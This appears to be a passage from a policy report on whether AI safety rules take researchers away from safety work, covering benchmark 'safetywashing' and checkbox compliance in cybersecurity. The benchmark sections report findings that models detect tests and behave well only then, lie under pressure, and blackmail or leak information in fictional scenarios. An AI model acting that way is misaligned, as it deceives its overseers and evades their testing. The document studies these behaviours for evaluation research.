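The two sides were partly counting different things. Barnes counted technical researchers, while Habryka was more concerned about organisers and communicators, whom he thinks the field needs more. He said technical safety research was among the less valuable kinds of work to add. So in his view, the field mainly gave up political advocacy. Even if his 60% figure were right, it would not show that evaluations had displaced the same amount of research on unsolved problems.

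Karnofsky made a different objection, writing that interest in evaluations came before the idea of conditional promises and that most people in AI safety work on neither. Habryka answered that almost half of all safety talent was at Anthropic and that most of its safety work in 2024 and 2025 had been oriented around the policy. Karnofsky replied that the policy had served as an organising framework for that work, and that much of it would have made sense anyway. Habryka then conceded that he had overstated the ratios, and guessed that the policy's priorities were responsible for perhaps 15% to 20% of the work at Anthropic. Multiplying this by his estimate of Anthropic's share of safety talent gives 7.5% to 10% of the field. That figure leaves out METR, Apollo and the other AI companies, but it is far below 60%.

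None of these figures comes from a survey, and Habryka's concession matters mostly because it goes against his own argument. The exchange also shows that the answer depends heavily on what people call evaluation. Barnes describes METR's purpose as finding out how dangerous current and near-future systems are, and doing the research needed to keep answering that question. By the definitions used here, much of this work is measurement science, so a person who leaves a university to do it has changed subject but is still doing research.

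Regulators need the same people. Barnes thought that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, was much larger than METR or Apollo. The EU's AI Office also needs staff who can tell a good model report from a bad one. The UK institute funds outside alignment research too, so public money can add to the field's research as well as draw staff away from it. Public hiring displaces research only while the supply of qualified people is fixed, and it gives newcomers a reason to qualify.

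### What papers, staff and patents show

Counts of published papers are the most direct data available. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI that five large AI companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. It classes 1,178 of them, with help from a language model, as research on safety and reliability. After adjustment for shared authorship, safety made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. But the companies' safety research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Only 4% of their papers covered areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation or persuasion, where products may harm people once in use. On medical uses, the universities produced 53 papers and the companies nine.

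Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a school of thought that prioritizes unlikely catastrophes, and do not discuss regulation as a cause. Their data end five months before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. The companies had already narrowed their published safety research before those duties applied, which is a reason to be cautious about blaming regulation for any later narrowing.

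Papers are also an imperfect record of research. The count excludes system cards, which contain much of the required work. It includes as alignment research many of the training methods that make a chatbot more useful to customers, so a rise in the total need not mean progress on unsolved problems. Published output fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, possibly because the company was keeping results from competitors. A safety team could therefore do as much work as before while publishing far less.

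Someone who repeated the count for 2026 could use universities as a comparison, since the state laws put their strictest duties on a few large companies. If safety papers on unsolved problems fell at the companies but held steady at the universities, the new rules and commercial secrecy would both be possible causes. The researcher would need staffing figures from the companies to tell them apart.

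Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China whose jobs involved red-teaming (attacking AI models to find their flaws) or closely related work. Their average age was 26, and more than half had less than a year's experience. If that is typical, some of this testing uses few senior researchers, which would make *h* high. But the sample is small and includes university researchers, and the testers' ages don't show whether they find the serious problems. Drawing on earlier work in organisational theory, Ren and colleagues warn that when an organisation cannot easily judge whether its safety work succeeds, it tends to build up procedures and divert resources from its main goals. Red-teaming can then become a formality, and a company might protect its researchers' time but gain little safety.

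Older industries have better statistics, though the analogy to AI is looser. Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer's *Environmental Regulation and Innovation* (1997) tracked American manufacturing industries over time. When an industry's spending on pollution rules rose, its research spending tended to rise afterwards, but there was little evidence that it obtained more patents. One reading is that regulation led firms to do research that helped them comply but produced few inventions. For AI, this would mean a large research budget, perhaps with a respectable *s*, but little progress on the most important problems. However, much useful research is never patented, and alignment researchers seldom apply for patents.

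Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre (2016), in *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change*, tested for crowding out more directly. They studied the EU's carbon market, which makes power stations and factories pay for their emissions, and compared regulated companies with similar unregulated ones. The market raised low-carbon patenting among regulated companies by as much as 10% without reducing their patenting in other technologies. Because those companies hold a small share of all low-carbon patents, the market raised Europe's total by nearly 1%.

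That result counts against the idea that companies can do only a fixed amount of research, which any new rule must reduce. It applies only partly to AI. A carbon price rewards a company for every tonne of emissions it avoids, by whatever method, so the company gains from a real invention, whereas a duty to publish a risk summary rewards it only for producing the summary. Industrial companies can also recruit from a large supply of engineers, while AI companies do not yet have a comparable supply of people who understand deceptive models.

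A company-wide average can hide how much time compliance takes from safety research. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier) cites an estimate that the average firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on regulatory tasks. At a hypothetical AI company with 5,000 equally paid staff, that would be the work of 67 people. Spread evenly, it would take 1.34% of each team's time, but if a safety team of 200 did all of it, it would take about a third of that team's time.

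Incidents can lead a company to reassign staff even without a new rule. In 2026, after several incidents, Anthropic reportedly moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. If the figure is right, they could put in 6,000 hours a week, more than eight times what the invented team spent on its whole summary. Because they came from product work, *h* was close to 1, and because most such work is engineering, *s* was probably close to zero. The sum is about 1, so the move should have left research roughly unchanged while improving the company's security, reliability and privacy.

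A frightening incident may therefore do more than a filing deadline to make a company find extra people. But the company responds only after the harm, and it chooses what to fix. The reporting duties in the new laws could strengthen the effect, since managers find it harder to play down an incident that officials know about.

### Whether AI can do the compliance work

If AI systems could do the compliance work themselves, *R* would shrink and the dispute over who does it would matter less. O'Keefe usually favours more AI regulation and Frazier less, but both argue that AI will probably be able to do many compliance tasks. They expect future systems to run safety tests, compile transparency reports, watch for incidents and notify regulators. Some developers already use AI models to attack other models in search of flaws. Their shorter article, *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy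 Capitalize?* (2026), cites the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who expects automation to push the cost of compliance towards zero if even modest predictions about AI come true.

O'Keefe and Frazier also list parts of compliance that would resist automation. An AI system cannot guard a data centre in person, some red-teaming needs people, and a mandatory six-month wait before a model's release takes six months however capable the company's software is. They add that compliance costs are only part of the burden, because a company may still have to move resources away from their most productive use. The displacement of research is a burden of this kind.

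Automation would probably help the invented safety team most with the tasks that took the least research time. Software can already draft a summary or track a filing date. The difficult part of a weapons evaluation is deciding whether the result means what it appears to mean, and running the same questionable test with a thousandth of the effort does not settle that. If AI systems become good enough to settle it, they will also be good enough to do other safety research, which will ease the shortage of researchers for both compliance and other safety work. Until then, automation mainly reduces clerical work, which is a real gain where researchers do that work themselves.

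If compliance reports take little work to produce, regulators may also ask for more of them, and a person will need to vouch for each one. An AI system that tests another may share its weaknesses, or may miss a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Checking the testing system would then become a research problem, so some of the time saved would go to more demanding work.

O'Keefe and Frazier propose an "automatability trigger," under which a law would take effect only after an official finds that AI can handle compliance cheaply and accurately. In their hypothetical example, a law against exporting models with certain risky abilities would take effect only once a tool could identify the models it covers, with no more than 1% false positives and 1% false negatives, for at most $10,000 per model. The trigger would spare small companies and avoid regulating before anyone knows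 how. They argue that AI too weak to automate compliance is probably also less dangerous, at least where the danger grows with general ability. They acknowledge that some risks may arrive before the trigger is met, and that an official hostile to regulation could delay the finding.

The trigger has a drawback for unsolved safety problems that its designers say little about. Nobody can confirm that a tool meets a 1% error limit without already knowing the right answers, and for a question such as whether a model is hiding its aims, nobody has them. A rule on that subject would never take effect, while rules on well-understood tests would take effect early. O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest favouring policies that are easier to automate, which would make the law favour what companies can already measure even more. Researchers might keep more of their time, but companies would have little legal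 reason to spend it on the problems the rules leave out.

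## Safety benchmarks that measure something other than safety

If rules favour tests that companies can already run, a good deal depends on what those tests measure. Many of them are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to score and compare models, and developers publish the scores as evidence of safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked dozens of safety benchmarks and concluded that around half largely tracked how capable a model was in general. A company can raise its score on such a benchmark by training a bigger model, which it would have done anyway. (Richard Ren, who led this work at the Center for AI Safety, is not the Ren who interviewed red-teamers in China.)

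Safetywashing means presenting something else, such as a gain in general capability, as progress in safety. People have also used the word for advertising and for honest mistakes, which call for different remedies.

### Where the word came from

*Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, adapted the word "safetywashing" from "greenwashing", the practice of making a company look less harmful to the environment than it is. Scholl's example was a new company that wanted to train models to operate every software interface in the world and described this as the "safest path to general intelligence". He guessed that the project would do more harm than good. The word may be older, since one commenter remembered hearing it often among people working on AI ethics in 2018.

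In the comments under the post, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety recommended a questionnaire for researchers to attach to any paper that they said would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. Another commenter compared it to the ethics forms that psychology students fill in just before a deadline, and feared it would push people with nothing to say about safety into claiming a benefit. A colleague of Hendrycks replied that a written claim at least gives critics something specific to attack. Hendrycks later contributed the idea for the 2024 paper, which used a measurement in place of the questionnaire's written explanations.

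Safetywashing ordinarily refers to misleading publicity. Vaintrob (2023), in *beware safety washing*, defined it as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe, or that safety is a high priority for a company, when this is not so. For example, a company might set up a safety team and feature it in the press but give it little power. Vaintrob accepted one reader's objection that outsiders can measure a factory's carbon emissions but nobody agrees on the right approach to AI safety, so the word could become a "bludgeon" against anyone with a different view.

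Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean capability work relabelled as safety research, though the relabelling need not be dishonest. A paper may count as safety research because a safety team wrote it or because its authors were applying for a safety grant, even if the technique improves safety no more than it improves everything else.

*Safety Washing*, a 2026 conference paper on superficial alignment, stretches the term to cover the "systematic overestimation" of safety by the tests themselves. By that definition, a developer who trusts a popular but poor benchmark is safety washing, even without deceiving anyone. Measurement error is a better name for this, and the difference matters legally. The state laws' ban on materially misleading statements might apply to a company that boasts about a powerless safety team, but it would be much harder to use against one that accurately reports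 its score on a benchmark everyone else uses.

### Measuring how much of a safety score is capability

Ren and colleagues began with 26 chat models and 12 well-known benchmarks of general ability, including mathematics problems, medical exam questions and tests of common sense. They rescaled each benchmark so that the models' scores had an average of zero and the same spread. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores on which the models differed most. This sum is a model's capability score. It captured about 71% of the variation in the benchmarks, so a model that did well on one usually did well on the others. The scores ran from −7.56 for a very small model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. They repeated the exercise with 27 base models, which have not yet had the training that turns a model into a chatbot.

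Next they ran the safety benchmarks on the same models and turned the scores round where necessary, so that a higher number always meant safer. For each benchmark they compared the models' order on safety with their order on capability, using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two rankings. If the two orders are the same, the correlation is 100%, and if one is the reverse of the other, it is −100%. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%.

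As a yardstick, the researchers note that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams built to test much the same thing, have a correlation of 81.5%. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low. Their results for chat models include these:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
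|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Choosing the truth over a common misconception | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving conversational answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
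| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding American stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to get past safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that would help with a biological weapon | −87.5% |

The researchers interpret a high correlation as a sign that a benchmark probably measures capability under another name and is open to safetywashing. A negative correlation means that safety by that measure gets worse as models improve. They also compared the scores with the computation used to train each model, for the 21 chat models where they could obtain or estimate it, and mostly got similar figures. For ETHICS, the correlation was 81.6%.

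Ren and colleagues found that arguments about what a benchmark should measure were a poor guide to what it did measure. Two sets of questions from the same bias benchmark, BBQ, had correlations of 76.8% and −37.3% with models' general capabilities. The text in the first set contains the answer, so a model mostly needs to read well, while the text in the second leaves the answer open, and a biased model answers with a stereotype.

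### A safety index that rises by itself

The table below gives an invented example in which a developer releases three versions of a model, each trained with ten times as much computation as the last. Nobody at the company does safety work. The company publishes a "safety index", the average of each version's scores on moral knowledge and on avoiding misconceptions.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
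|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of safety work | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| General exam (%) | 55 | 69 | 82 |
| Moral knowledge (%) | 60 | 74 | 85 |
| Avoids misconceptions (%) | 48 | 62 | 77 |
| **Published safety index** | **54** | **68** | **81** |
| Resists jailbreaks (%) | 70 | 66 | 61 |
| Does not flatter the user (%) | 58 | 50 | 41 |

Every figure is accurate, and the index has risen by 27 points. But the index is exactly one point below the exam score each time, so anyone who knew the exam score could have predicted it. The two results the company left out both got worse. Making the company include them would not entirely solve the problem, because the average of all four safety scores would still rise, from 59 to 66.

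### What the correlation leaves open

A hospital that buys a chatbot cares whether it gets drug doses right, and a more capable model usually will. Ren and colleagues accept that capability can reduce some harms directly. They expect more capable systems to cause fewer random accidents, and in their data more capable chat models tended to be better at recognising false statements made up by an AI, with a correlation of 57%. But they argue that growing capability also makes deliberate misuse more dangerous, as the WMDP results suggest, and that safety researchers should work on problems that will not shrink as models grow. A high correlation matters less to the hospital, which gets a more accurate chatbot either way, than to someone who wants to know whether a rule has led a company to do any safety work.

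A correlation across models also cannot show the effect of a particular safety method. Suppose a training method adds ten points to any model's TruthfulQA score. If every developer adopts it, the models keep the same order and the correlation stays at 81.2%, even though the method works. The sample is also less varied than it looks, because eight of the 26 chat models are different sizes of Qwen-1.5 and the main analysis left out closed models such as GPT-4o. Companies that can afford more computation may also do more safety training, which would produce a correlation even if capability did not improve safety.

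Comparing the same model before and after a method is applied removes most of these problems. Ren and colleagues agree that this can isolate the method's effect, and illustrate it with calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure, is a kind of average error, so lower is better. In a simple case, it equals the square of the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, plus accuracy × (1 − accuracy). A model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time has no gap but scores 0.24. An overconfident model that is 95% confident and right 85% of the time scores better, at about 0.14 (0.01 + 0.1275). On a single model whose accuracy stays the same, the Brier score shows whether calibration has improved, but between models it mostly reflects differences in accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy on a general knowledge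 test was 95.5%, compared with 20.1% for a measure of the confidence gap alone.

Researchers could agree to use such scores only on a single model, but Ren and colleagues doubt that the agreement would last once a score became popular. They point to image recognition, where researchers proposed measures that adjusted for capability, but later papers gradually stopped using them. They prefer benchmarks with the adjustment built in.

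A benchmark can also have a low correlation with capability because it measures nothing of interest. The share of a model's answers with an even number of words would probably be unrelated to capability, but it would be worthless as a measure of safety. Ren and colleagues say that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good. They are less cautious about strongly negative correlations, and class the WMDP tests as generally not prone to safetywashing. That is fair for a company whose models are becoming more capable, since the score falls as capability rises. But the biosecurity score has a −87.5% correlation with capability, almost as strong as QuALITY's positive one, so a company could improve its score by releasing a weaker model.

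### Later tests and newer benchmarks

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, a preprint by independent researchers, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on benchmarks for agents, models that take actions with software tools. They measured capability by combining two knowledge tests, one of which was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Researchers had also used GPQA as a benchmark for supervising advanced AI, and Ren and colleagues had found a 77.7% correlation between its scores and capability.

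Capability correlated with success at ordinary customer-service tasks (0.60, or 60% in the notation above), but much less consistently with safety. More capable models were more likely to blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios (−0.44 between capability and good behaviour), and they were hardly better or worse at resisting jailbreaks (0.08). When Wang and colleagues added newer models, for a total of about 40, these figures moved to −0.16 and 0.34, though the change could be due to chance. All four safety figures are well below the 80% correlations of 2024, which suggests that tests of how a model behaves are easier to separate from capability than tests of what it knows. Ren and colleagues had drawn this distinction tentatively and warned against relying on it without measurement.

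The preprint also shows how much a correlation depends on the choice of models and scoring rule. Two of the safety benchmarks showed a strong trade-off across seven models (a correlation of −0.64), which disappeared with 18 (0.02). In R-Judge, one of the benchmarks, a model reads records of an agent's actions and labels each one safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.690. That beat five of the 21 real models, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

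AgentHarm scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails counts as safe. The small Llama-3.1-8B got the highest safety score among 18 models, but it also wrongly flagged 96% of the harmless records in R-Judge as unsafe. AgentHarm scores still correlated well with a separate jailbreak test (0.72) after the researchers controlled for capability. Both tests measure willingness to help with harm, so this correlation is some evidence that they reflect a real trait beyond general capability, though not safety as a whole.

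*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), of which Ren was also lead author, was meant to avoid the fault he had found in other benchmarks. It separates honesty from accuracy by asking a model the same factual question in two ways. One prompt pressures the model to say something false, for example in a press statement, and several neutral prompts establish what it "believes". The benchmark counts a statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicts the neutral answers, whether or not those answers are true. Across 27 models, training computation correlated positively with accuracy (87.3%) and negatively with honesty (−59.9%). Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%.

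MASK is a better test of honesty than TruthfulQA, but it has a weakness like R-Judge's. It does not count a model as lying if the model evades the question or holds no consistent belief, so a model that evaded every question would score 100%. Some of the fall in honesty as models get larger may also come from small models knowing too little to contradict themselves.

Targeted safety work does seem to improve some safety scores more than general gains in capability do. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of failures in AI agents, reports that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than general capability growth would predict. A safety benchmark should be able to detect this kind of difference.

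Models can often recognise when they are being tested, the problem behind the invented team's postponed experiment. This distorts tests of behaviour more than tests of knowledge. MASK avoids prompts with names like "ABC Company" or "John Doe" because such details can reveal that a prompt is a test. If more capable models are better at spotting tests, their safety scores could rise with capability while their behaviour in use stayed the same. The 2024 method would detect the correlation between safety scores and capability, but it could not distinguish test recognition from a real improvement in safety.

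Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that about 79% relied mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates, and just 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms. A pass rate is also a poor guide to how often harm will occur. Claude 3 Haiku refused similar shares of requests in a self-harm category (97.8%) and a hate and toxicity category (95.1%). But people make hate and toxicity requests more often, so Yu and colleagues estimate that about seven times as many of them go unrefused.

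### A law that asks for "safety evaluations"

If a law requires "safety evaluations" without specifying which, a company can comply by publishing its scores on moral knowledge and common misconceptions, as the invented developer did. These benchmarks are cheap to run, and the scores will probably rise with each release. Something similar has already happened without a law. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind reported results on the easier BBQ questions as a safety measure for its Gemma models, though the benchmark's creators had included those questions only as a contrast to the harder ones. Ren and colleagues also think that companies are especially prone to safetywashing under regulatory scrutiny. If so, a vague law could produce more of it.

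Such a law would displace little research, because running a few benchmarks takes little time. It would also give the company no reason to do more research, while letting it tell the public that it had met its legal duty to test for safety. Someone who looks only at how many hours compliance takes from the safety team could easily miss this failure.

The state laws are narrower than the imagined one. They ask for assessments of catastrophic risk, and more capable models look less safe on tests of weapons knowledge, so greater capability alone will not improve those results. But as with incident reports, a company can find fewer risks by searching less thoroughly, much as AgentHarm counts an incompetent attempt at harm as safe.

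Lawmakers could name the benchmarks instead, but good safety benchmarks do not stay good for long (a problem covered in "Fixing early AI tests in technical standards"). On TruthfulQA, for example, larger models at first did worse because they had absorbed more popular misconceptions, but still larger ones later did better. A safer rule would require information that makes any score easier to interpret. Ren and colleagues want new safety evaluations to report how their scores correlate with capability. Wang and colleagues want the full counts of correct and incorrect judgements on safe and unsafe cases, which would expose a model that always answers "unsafe". A regulator could also require a comparison of the same model before and after safety training, which only the company can run.

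These requirements have drawbacks. A company cannot calculate a reliable correlation from its own few models, so a public body would probably have to test many companies' models and repeat the work as new ones appeared. The explanations could also become a form that staff fill in on the last afternoon, as the commenter under Scholl's post feared. Still, outside researchers could check a published correlation, which they can't do with a company's general assurance that it takes safety seriously.

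None of this helps with a danger that has no benchmark. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, cite the 2024 findings in arguing that policy based only on existing evidence will neglect whatever is hard to measure. They want regulation to begin by helping people identify and study risks. Much of that work appears to remain, since 170 of the 210 benchmarks Yu and colleagues counted tested for dangers researchers already understood, and only two tested for dangers nobody had foreseen.

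## Checkbox compliance in cybersecurity

AI safety rules are too new to show how companies behave after ten years of inspections, but the United States has had computer security rules since the Computer Security Act of 1987. Researchers have studied what shops, hospitals, power companies and city governments do to satisfy them. Critics complain of checkbox compliance, which means meeting the letter of a requirement without achieving its purpose.

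Cybersecurity, like AI safety, is hard to measure by outcomes. A year without a known break-in may mean that the defences worked, that nobody attacked, or that nobody noticed a break-in. Inspectors therefore check for practices that ought to prevent break-ins, as a proxy for security. The two fields also overlap, since the state AI laws require large developers to explain how they protect their models' files.

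### From a list of controls to a certificate

A security standard is mostly a list of controls, which are things an organisation must do, such as encrypting stored data or closing the accounts of people who leave. An assessor checks the organisation against the list. An organisation that passes gets a certificate or report to show to banks, customers or regulators.

*Compliance Cautions*, a 2020 study of three American standards by Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, describes how checkbox compliance works for payment cards. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) covers every organisation that stores, processes or transmits card data for the major brands. Visa led the first version in 2004, and five card companies set up a council in 2006 to maintain it. The 2016 version had 851 controls. Specially qualified assessors visit in teams of one to three, and how often they come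 depends on how many card payments the organisation handles. According to one assessor, a company that fails may pay between $5,000 and $100,000 a month until it fixes the problem. He also said that companies often put off repairs, then assign one or two people full-time for 30 to 40 days before an inspection to finish just in time.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, sets out its own scheme in Publication 1075, which applies to the federal, state and local agencies that receive tax records from it. IRS staff audit these agencies, and one that keeps failing can lose access to the records but pays no fine. The threat of losing access is weak, because an agency can apply for a six-month waiver and, under the 2016 text, renew it indefinitely.

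New York City's cyber command, which oversees the security of 143 city departments and agencies, had an IRS audit in early 2018. Three auditors worked through the publication line by line. The command's compliance team and several technicians spent about four months preparing. Because eight of the command's staff worked only on compliance, much of the preparation probably didn't take time from other security work, but the technicians did have other security duties.

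### What a perfect inspection leaves open

Stevens and colleagues studied the security problems that could remain at an organisation that complied fully with a standard. Six researchers, with an average of 14 years' experience in digital security, read the 2016 versions of PCI DSS and Publication 1075 and a 2014 standard for the electric grid, CIP 007-6. They recorded each passage that could leave an organisation less secure if staff followed it exactly, and dropped any on which they could not all agree. They rated 28 of the remaining 148 issues as high or extremely high risk.

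They then asked four experts to judge 49 of the issues. Two worked on compliance for New York's cyber command, one advised financial companies on card security, and one had helped write the grid standards. All four had seen auditors use these documents as line-by-line checklists.

| Standard | Controls | Issues found | Judged by experts | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
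| IRS Publication 1075 | 309 | 81 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| PCI DSS | 851 | 46 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Grid standard CIP 007-6 | 79 | 21 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 1,239 | 148 | 49 | 36 | 10 | 3 |

The researchers describe the 36 confirmed issues as present in the experts' own environments, but they also counted issues that an expert had seen cause trouble in the past. They showed the experts the most serious issues first, so the experts might not have confirmed the same share of all 148. Only one of the 36 came from the grid standard. The expert on that standard pointed out that other documents in the same family cover some of the gaps, while the researchers had read each document alone.

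The New York experts rejected two issues because the city did more than the IRS required. For example, the IRS publication's definition of sensitive information left out the names of a taxpayer's spouse and dependants, but the city encrypted whole tax records. An agency that did only what the publication asked would have left those names unencrypted.

Some controls made security worse. Publication 1075 required staff to change their passwords regularly, which encourages them to write the passwords down near their desks. That part of the document contained about half of its issues, and the IRS had copied it from guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had since updated twice. PCI DSS applied extra checks to wireless scanning and automated monitoring only if a company chose to use them, so a company could avoid failing those checks by not using the tools.

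### A shop that passes and stays exposed

A company could comply fully with the 2016 version of PCI DSS and still be exposed, because the standard applied its safeguards only to the part of the company's network that held card data. For example, a hypothetical chain of shops could put its payment systems on a separate section of its network and secure that section perfectly, while its office network still had an old server running the staff rota, with no recent updates and an easily guessed password.

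The assessor finds every control in place in the payment section and passes the company. An attacker then easily takes over the rota server. From there he can study the network and look for a way into the payment section, for instance by a known technique for passing traffic between sections meant to be separate. If he finds one, he reaches the card data without attacking the payment section from outside. No control has failed, because none applied to the rota server.

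The researchers rated the damage from such an attack as critical but its likelihood as low, since it requires a combination of several weaknesses, and they rated the overall risk as moderate. The narrow scope was also partly sensible, because separating card data from everything else protects it and lets a company concentrate its spending where the data is. But the rule also gave companies a reason to shrink the area that auditors would examine, and some organisations have rebuilt their networks to do so. This is another example of the multitask problem, with effort moving to the machines that auditors examine.

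When the researchers submitted their findings, the group drafting version 4 of PCI DSS replied that it had already extended the guidelines to the whole network. The study therefore describes the standard as of 2016 and is weak evidence about later versions.

The retailer Target is the best-known American example of a company breached after passing a security assessment. Auditors certified it as PCI-compliant in September 2013, and it suffered a massive data breach that November. The dates alone don't show whether the standard lacked a control that Target needed, the auditors missed a control that wasn't working, or Target let something lapse after the audit. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and only the first would be a flaw in the standard's contents. One breach also doesn't show how many certified companies avoided a similar attack because of a control the standard required.

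### Organisations that did more than the list

*Above and Beyond*, a 2022 follow-up by Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, surveyed 40 American security professionals, most of them in government, information technology and education. Thirty-seven said their organisations had added measures beyond what they understood the rules to require, which suggests that compliance had not used up all the effort those organisations were willing to make. Ten thought compliance protected their organisations adequately from most threats, 23 thought it did not, and seven were unsure.

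Critics of standards can cite this result. The most common addition, reported by 32 people, was multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. That is a fairly basic precaution to be missing from a required minimum. Ten participants said that compliance did not address new kinds of threat, and one said published standards served only to resolve "known or historic issues".

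Supporters of regulation can also cite this evidence, because the rules had not stopped these organisations from doing more. One participant called compliance "a starting point not a destination", which is how most regulators would describe a minimum standard.

The reasons for the extra measures do not clearly support either side. Unprompted, 21 participants said that past security incidents had led their organisations to add measures. Twenty mentioned budgets as a key factor. Some said that a breach helped the security team get funding, and one observed that a team with perfect security would lose its budget to someone who seemed to need it more. Many of these organisations, then, did the extra work only after actual harm.

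The survey could not show what the same organisations would have done without a standard. The participants were volunteers, so people with strong views on compliance were probably overrepresented. Some may also have listed measures that their standards already required. The researchers could check only some of the answers, and some standards were too vague to tell what they required.

There is a further difficulty in applying the result to AI. An organisation that wants multi-factor authentication can buy it, and no company can buy a reliable test for whether a model is hiding its aims. Going beyond the required minimum costs far more when the next step is a research project. (Anthropic's experience, in which a published security target drew effort towards a few measures, is in "Do compliance duties take researchers away from AI safety problems?")

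### Certificates that told buyers little

The strongest case against a certificate is that products with it are no safer than products without it. Mandal, Ami and colleagues, in *“Belt and suspenders” or “just red tape”?*, tested this for phone apps that control household devices such as cameras. By January 2023 the ioXt alliance, which runs its own security standard, had certified 11 such apps. The researchers searched the apps' code for ten common mistakes in using encryption and found 35 vulnerabilities in nine of the 11 certified apps and 22 in eight of 11 comparable uncertified apps.

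There were too few apps for the higher count among the certified ones to mean much, and the two groups had similar rates of most kinds of mistake. A buyer would still have learned almost nothing about these mistakes from the certificate, though it may have been more informative about mistakes the researchers did not check.

One app contained code that looked like an attempt to fool an inspector. It used a weak form of encryption that turns identical pieces of data into identical coded pieces, so patterns show through. The programmer had assembled the weak method's name from altered fragments of a strong method's name, so that anyone skimming the code would see the strong one. None of the three automated checking tools the researchers tried detected it.

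Even so, Mandal and colleagues could not show that any of the apps broke the standard. Some criteria left testers much discretion, and others applied only "where possible". The vendor also chooses and pays the laboratory that tests its product, a conflict of interest examined in "Whether outside audits keep compliance honest". Most of the 173 users the researchers surveyed trusted certified apps, and still did after reading about scenarios in which certification had failed.

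The most prominent case of 2026 involves more serious accusations but weaker evidence. Delve, a start-up valued at $300 million, sold software to help companies through SOC 2, an audit that suppliers use to show customers that they protect their data. In March, the anonymous exposé *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) accused the company of fabricating evidence and writing auditors' conclusions, which audit firms then approved without checking. According to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical and contained the same typing error. Delve disputes the accusations and says the reports look alike because they use standard templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*.

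A template would copy a typing error into every report, so matching text doesn't show whether anyone tested the customers' security before signing. If nobody did, the customers may have paid for certificates that are no evidence of their own systems' security, and IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that the customers, rather than Delve, may be legally exposed.

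The Delve case is relevant to the hope that software will take over AI companies' compliance work. Delve's selling point was speed, which software could provide either by gathering real evidence faster or by producing convincing but meaningless evidence. A customer could not easily have told from the finished report which kind of software it had bought.

### Hospitals under legal pressure

There is more data on American hospitals, because their security spending and their breaches are both on record. Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, studied 2,386 of them from 2005 to 2009. They separated proactive investment, made before a breach, from reactive investment, made in response to one, and included a variable for legal pressure on the hospital.

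The study uses a hazard ratio to compare how quickly security failures occur in different circumstances. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means fewer failures. In one version of the analysis, which valued each hospital's security measures at market prices, each extra unit of proactive investment had a ratio of 0.960, so failures occurred about 4% less often. The ratio for reactive investment was 0.998, which is almost no difference.

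Legal pressure weakened the link between proactive investment and security. For hospitals under such pressure, the ratio is 0.960 × 1.032, or about 0.991, so the gain from each unit of investment falls from 4% to less than 1%. Kwon and Johnson concluded that voluntary investment improves security more than mandated investment does. One explanation, from Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary*, is that a hospital with a mandate may work towards it instead of analysing the threats it faces.

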